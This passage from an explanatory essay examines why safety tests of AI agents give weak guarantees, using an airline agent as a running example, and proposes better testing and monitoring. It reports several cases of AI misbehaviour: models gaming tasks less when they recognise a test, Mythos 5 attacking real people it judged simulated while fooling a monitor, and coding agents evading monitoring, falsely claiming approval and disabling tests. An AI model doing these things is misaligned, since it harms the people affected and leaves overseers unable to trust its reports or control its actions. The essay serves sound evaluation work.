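The tester has to divide her usual upper bound by 1 − r, where r is the share of tests the agent recognises. After 299 clean tests, the usual bound is 1 per cent. The bound on p rises to 1.75 per cent if the agent recognises 43 per cent of the tests, and to 10 per cent if it recognises 90 per cent. If it recognises every test, even a million clean results set no limit on what it does in use.

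Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. It cites one study in which awareness of being tested raised a model's refusal rate and another in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions, but it also reports contrary evidence.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that safety tests can make agents look worse than they are in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared six models' decisions in tests with comparable decisions in real use, such as those made after an agent met a warning or a restriction. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often misidentified what a test was for. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming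 the right objective and naming a wrong one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that seems to contradict this. The task gave models a chance to cheat by taking a shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but the previous version, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57 to 53 per cent. This may be compatible with the earlier finding, because the added line revealed what the test measured as well as the fact that it was a test. Fable 5.2 also hardly ever cheated in most of the benchmark's planted traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring. The author calls these results tentative.

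The model's belief about what a test is for therefore seems to matter, and a single awareness rate can hide this. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes suspecting that a test measures ability from suspecting that it measures safety, and warns that the overall rate can change while the part relevant to safety does not. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, likewise recommends that anyone who bases a safety claim on a benchmark specify which kind of awareness they measured.

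A model may also break a rule because it concludes that nothing around it is real. Anthropic had a similar incident with Mythos 5. In a simulation of that incident, two newer Claude models took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result implies for real use. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89 per cent of UK AISI's hacking exercises, which makes its 32 per cent attack rate hard to interpret.

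In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. UK AISI found that the model often justified this belief with evidence that did not support it. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating violations as important evidence even when the model has stated that its surroundings are simulated. If the FAQ agent mistakes a customer for a tester and changes a seat, the change still affects a real customer.

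### One test and a million customers

Even if the agent behaves the same way in tests and in use, it gets many more chances to fail in use. If it passes about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1 per cent. If the true rate is that high, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 requests is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The table shows how this chance grows with use.

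| Failure rate | 1,000 requests | 10,000 requests | 1 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |

Suppose the airline will accept at most a 5 per cent chance of any breach in N requests. The tester needs a failure rate p low enough that (1 − p)ᴺ is at least 0.95. To establish that rate with 95 per cent confidence, she needs n clean tests such that (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05. Dividing the logarithms gives

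n / N = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

She therefore needs about 58 clean tests for every request she wants to vouch for. That means roughly 58,400 tests for 1,000 requests and 58 million for a million.

The upper bound is pessimistic, since the true rate may be much lower. A tester who starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely can average over all of them. After n clean tests, her probability that the next m requests will also be clean is

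∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 2,995 clean tests, the chance of at least one breach in the next 1,000 requests is 25 per cent, not 63. But the chance of no breach in the next 2,995 requests is only about 50 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that, under a similar starting belief, safety-critical software that has run for some time without failing has roughly an even chance of running for the same time again without failing.

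Butler and Finelli concluded in the same year that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that such software needs. If a flight-control system may fail at most once in a billion hours, testers need three billion hours without a failure by the rule of three, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand. Adding backup systems doesn't solve the problem. If a filter and a permission each fail once in 1,000 requests, they fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent, and checking this directly would again take millions of tests.

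Although she can't rule out rare failures, a tester may be able to predict which requests are likely to cause one soon. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, define T as the number of replies a model gives to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one:

T = min{j ≥ 1 : reply j is unsafe}

If the replies are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, T averages 1/p. The definition also works when each attempt depends on earlier ones, as when an attacker keeps revising a message.

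For most prompts, the tester runs out of money before she sees an unsafe reply, so she learns only that T exceeds the number of runs. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end of a trial, and Davidov and colleagues adapt their statistics. The aim is to calculate a number L for each prompt such that, for at least 90 per cent of new prompts, the first unsafe reply does not come before reply L. The method has four steps:

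1. Train a model on one set of prompts to predict T.
2. Take a second set of prompts and decide how many runs each will get before seeing any replies.
3. Among the prompts with enough runs to check the prediction, count how often an unsafe reply came too early. Give each of these prompts a weight of 1 divided by its chance of getting that many runs.
4. Choose the highest predictions that keep the estimated share of errors at or below 10 per cent.

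Suppose the prediction is 50 for each of 1,000 airline requests, and the tester runs a random 200 of them 50 times each. The agent breaks the rule before the 50th run on 12 of the 200. Each sampled request stands for five, so the estimated error rate is 12 × 5 / 1,000, or 6 per cent, and she can keep the prediction. This takes 10,000 conversations instead of 50,000.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than this estimate. At 95 per cent confidence, the paper's general theorem allows up to 41 percentage points of additional error in this example, and reducing that to five points would take about 66,000 requests. The theorem also assumes that future requests come from the same source as the second set. The method could help the airline decide which kinds of request need stronger checks, but it doesn't establish that any request will always be safe.

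### Results that expire

A test result applies only to the agent that was tested, so the old upper bound no longer holds if the airline gives the agent a new model, different instructions or another tool. In UK AISI's hacking exercises, the rate of attempted deliveries by OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. A developer who had relied on GPT-5.5's result would have had no warning of this increase when she upgraded. Findings about testing itself can also stop holding for newer models, since one added line about a benchmark hardly affected Fable 5.1's behaviour but greatly changed the next version's.

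The nine database commands that check the FAQ agent's login do not involve a language model, so their results remain valid when the airline changes models, unlike the results of testing the agent's refusals.

Repeating the tests after every change is a remedy only if they detect the changes that matter. Yadav's tests missed nearly all of the seven faults planted in an airline agent. One fault cut the airline's policy down to its first 40 per cent. More than half of the 90 generated tests exercised something the cut affected, yet the pass rate fell by only two percentage points, well within the noise.

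Yadav's experiment also shows how a single run before the change can mislead. When Yadav removed the cancellation tool, three hand-written tests that had each passed once before failed. Yadav then ran all seven hand-written tests involving that tool three more times on both the damaged agent and the original. The damaged agent passed none of its 21 runs, but the original passed only three, all on the same task. Two of the three tests that had passed at first did not pass again even with the tool in place, so part of the measured damage was due to lucky first runs.

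More varied tests helped a little. Yadav compared sets of 30 generated tests. A set containing only straightforward requests detected none of the seven faults. Sets that also included edge cases and difficult but legitimate customers detected a fault in 6 of 140 trials. Five of those six trials detected the same fault, which made the agent transfer every customer to a human.

For faults like that one, Yadav proposes comparing what the agent does before and after a change, such as which tools it calls and how often it refuses or transfers a customer. The airline could run the same probes on both versions and compare how often the agent attempts a seat change. If attempts rise from 2 to 40 per 1,000 conversations, the agent's behavior has changed, even if a permission blocked every attempt and every test still passes. Yadav has not yet tested this approach, and an increase in attempts would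 only show the tester where to investigate.

### Updating the estimate from use

Defenders of testing can reply that the airline doesn't have to rely on one estimate. It can keep testing and monitor the agent's conversations with customers, which gives it a large sample of the requests it cares about. Suppose it checks the booking database after 20,000 customer conversations and finds no forbidden seat change. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate for that period's traffic is then 0.015 per cent, much lower than 3,000 tests could support. If it finds one, the prohibition has failed, but the upper bound is still only 0.024 per cent.

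These bounds assume that the monitor catches every violation. If it catches only half, the bounds double. Users may not report violations, so somebody has to look for them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people had used coding agents for real work. Severe cases of evading monitoring appeared in about 2 per cent of sessions, as did severe cases of misrepresenting success. Some agents claimed approval that a reviewing agent had never given. Others wrote that they should not disable tests and then disabled them, so the gap between judgement and action exists outside experiments too.

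A monitor that relies on the agent's own explanation can miss the cases that matter most. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, the software Anthropic used to review its models' activity would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in the company's own incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. The airline should compare seats in the database, whatever the agent says.

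Monitoring also comes too late for the customer whose seat has changed, and a single violation of some prohibitions is a disaster. It is most useful when violations can be reversed, or when another restriction stops the attempt and records it.

To learn whether its tests predict use, the airline has to compare the two directly. Hsu and Arnesen define the gap as the difference between an agent's performance in a test and on comparable decisions in real use, and OpenAI has begun to track it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and audits that try to provoke failures.

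The airline could do this with attempts to call update_seat, which are harmless because its permission settings block them. Before each release, the tester would use a random sample of recent requests to predict how often the FAQ agent will attempt the call, and write the prediction down. After a month, she would compare it with the logs. If she predicted 5 attempts per 1,000 conversations and finds 6, her tests were a good guide for that version. If she finds 50, either customers are sending kinds of requests that weren't in her sample or the agent behaves differently in tests.

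Several accurate predictions in a row, across changes of model, would be good evidence that her tests predict ordinary use. They would be weaker evidence about attacks nobody has tried yet, and about violations too rare to appear in the tests or the logs.
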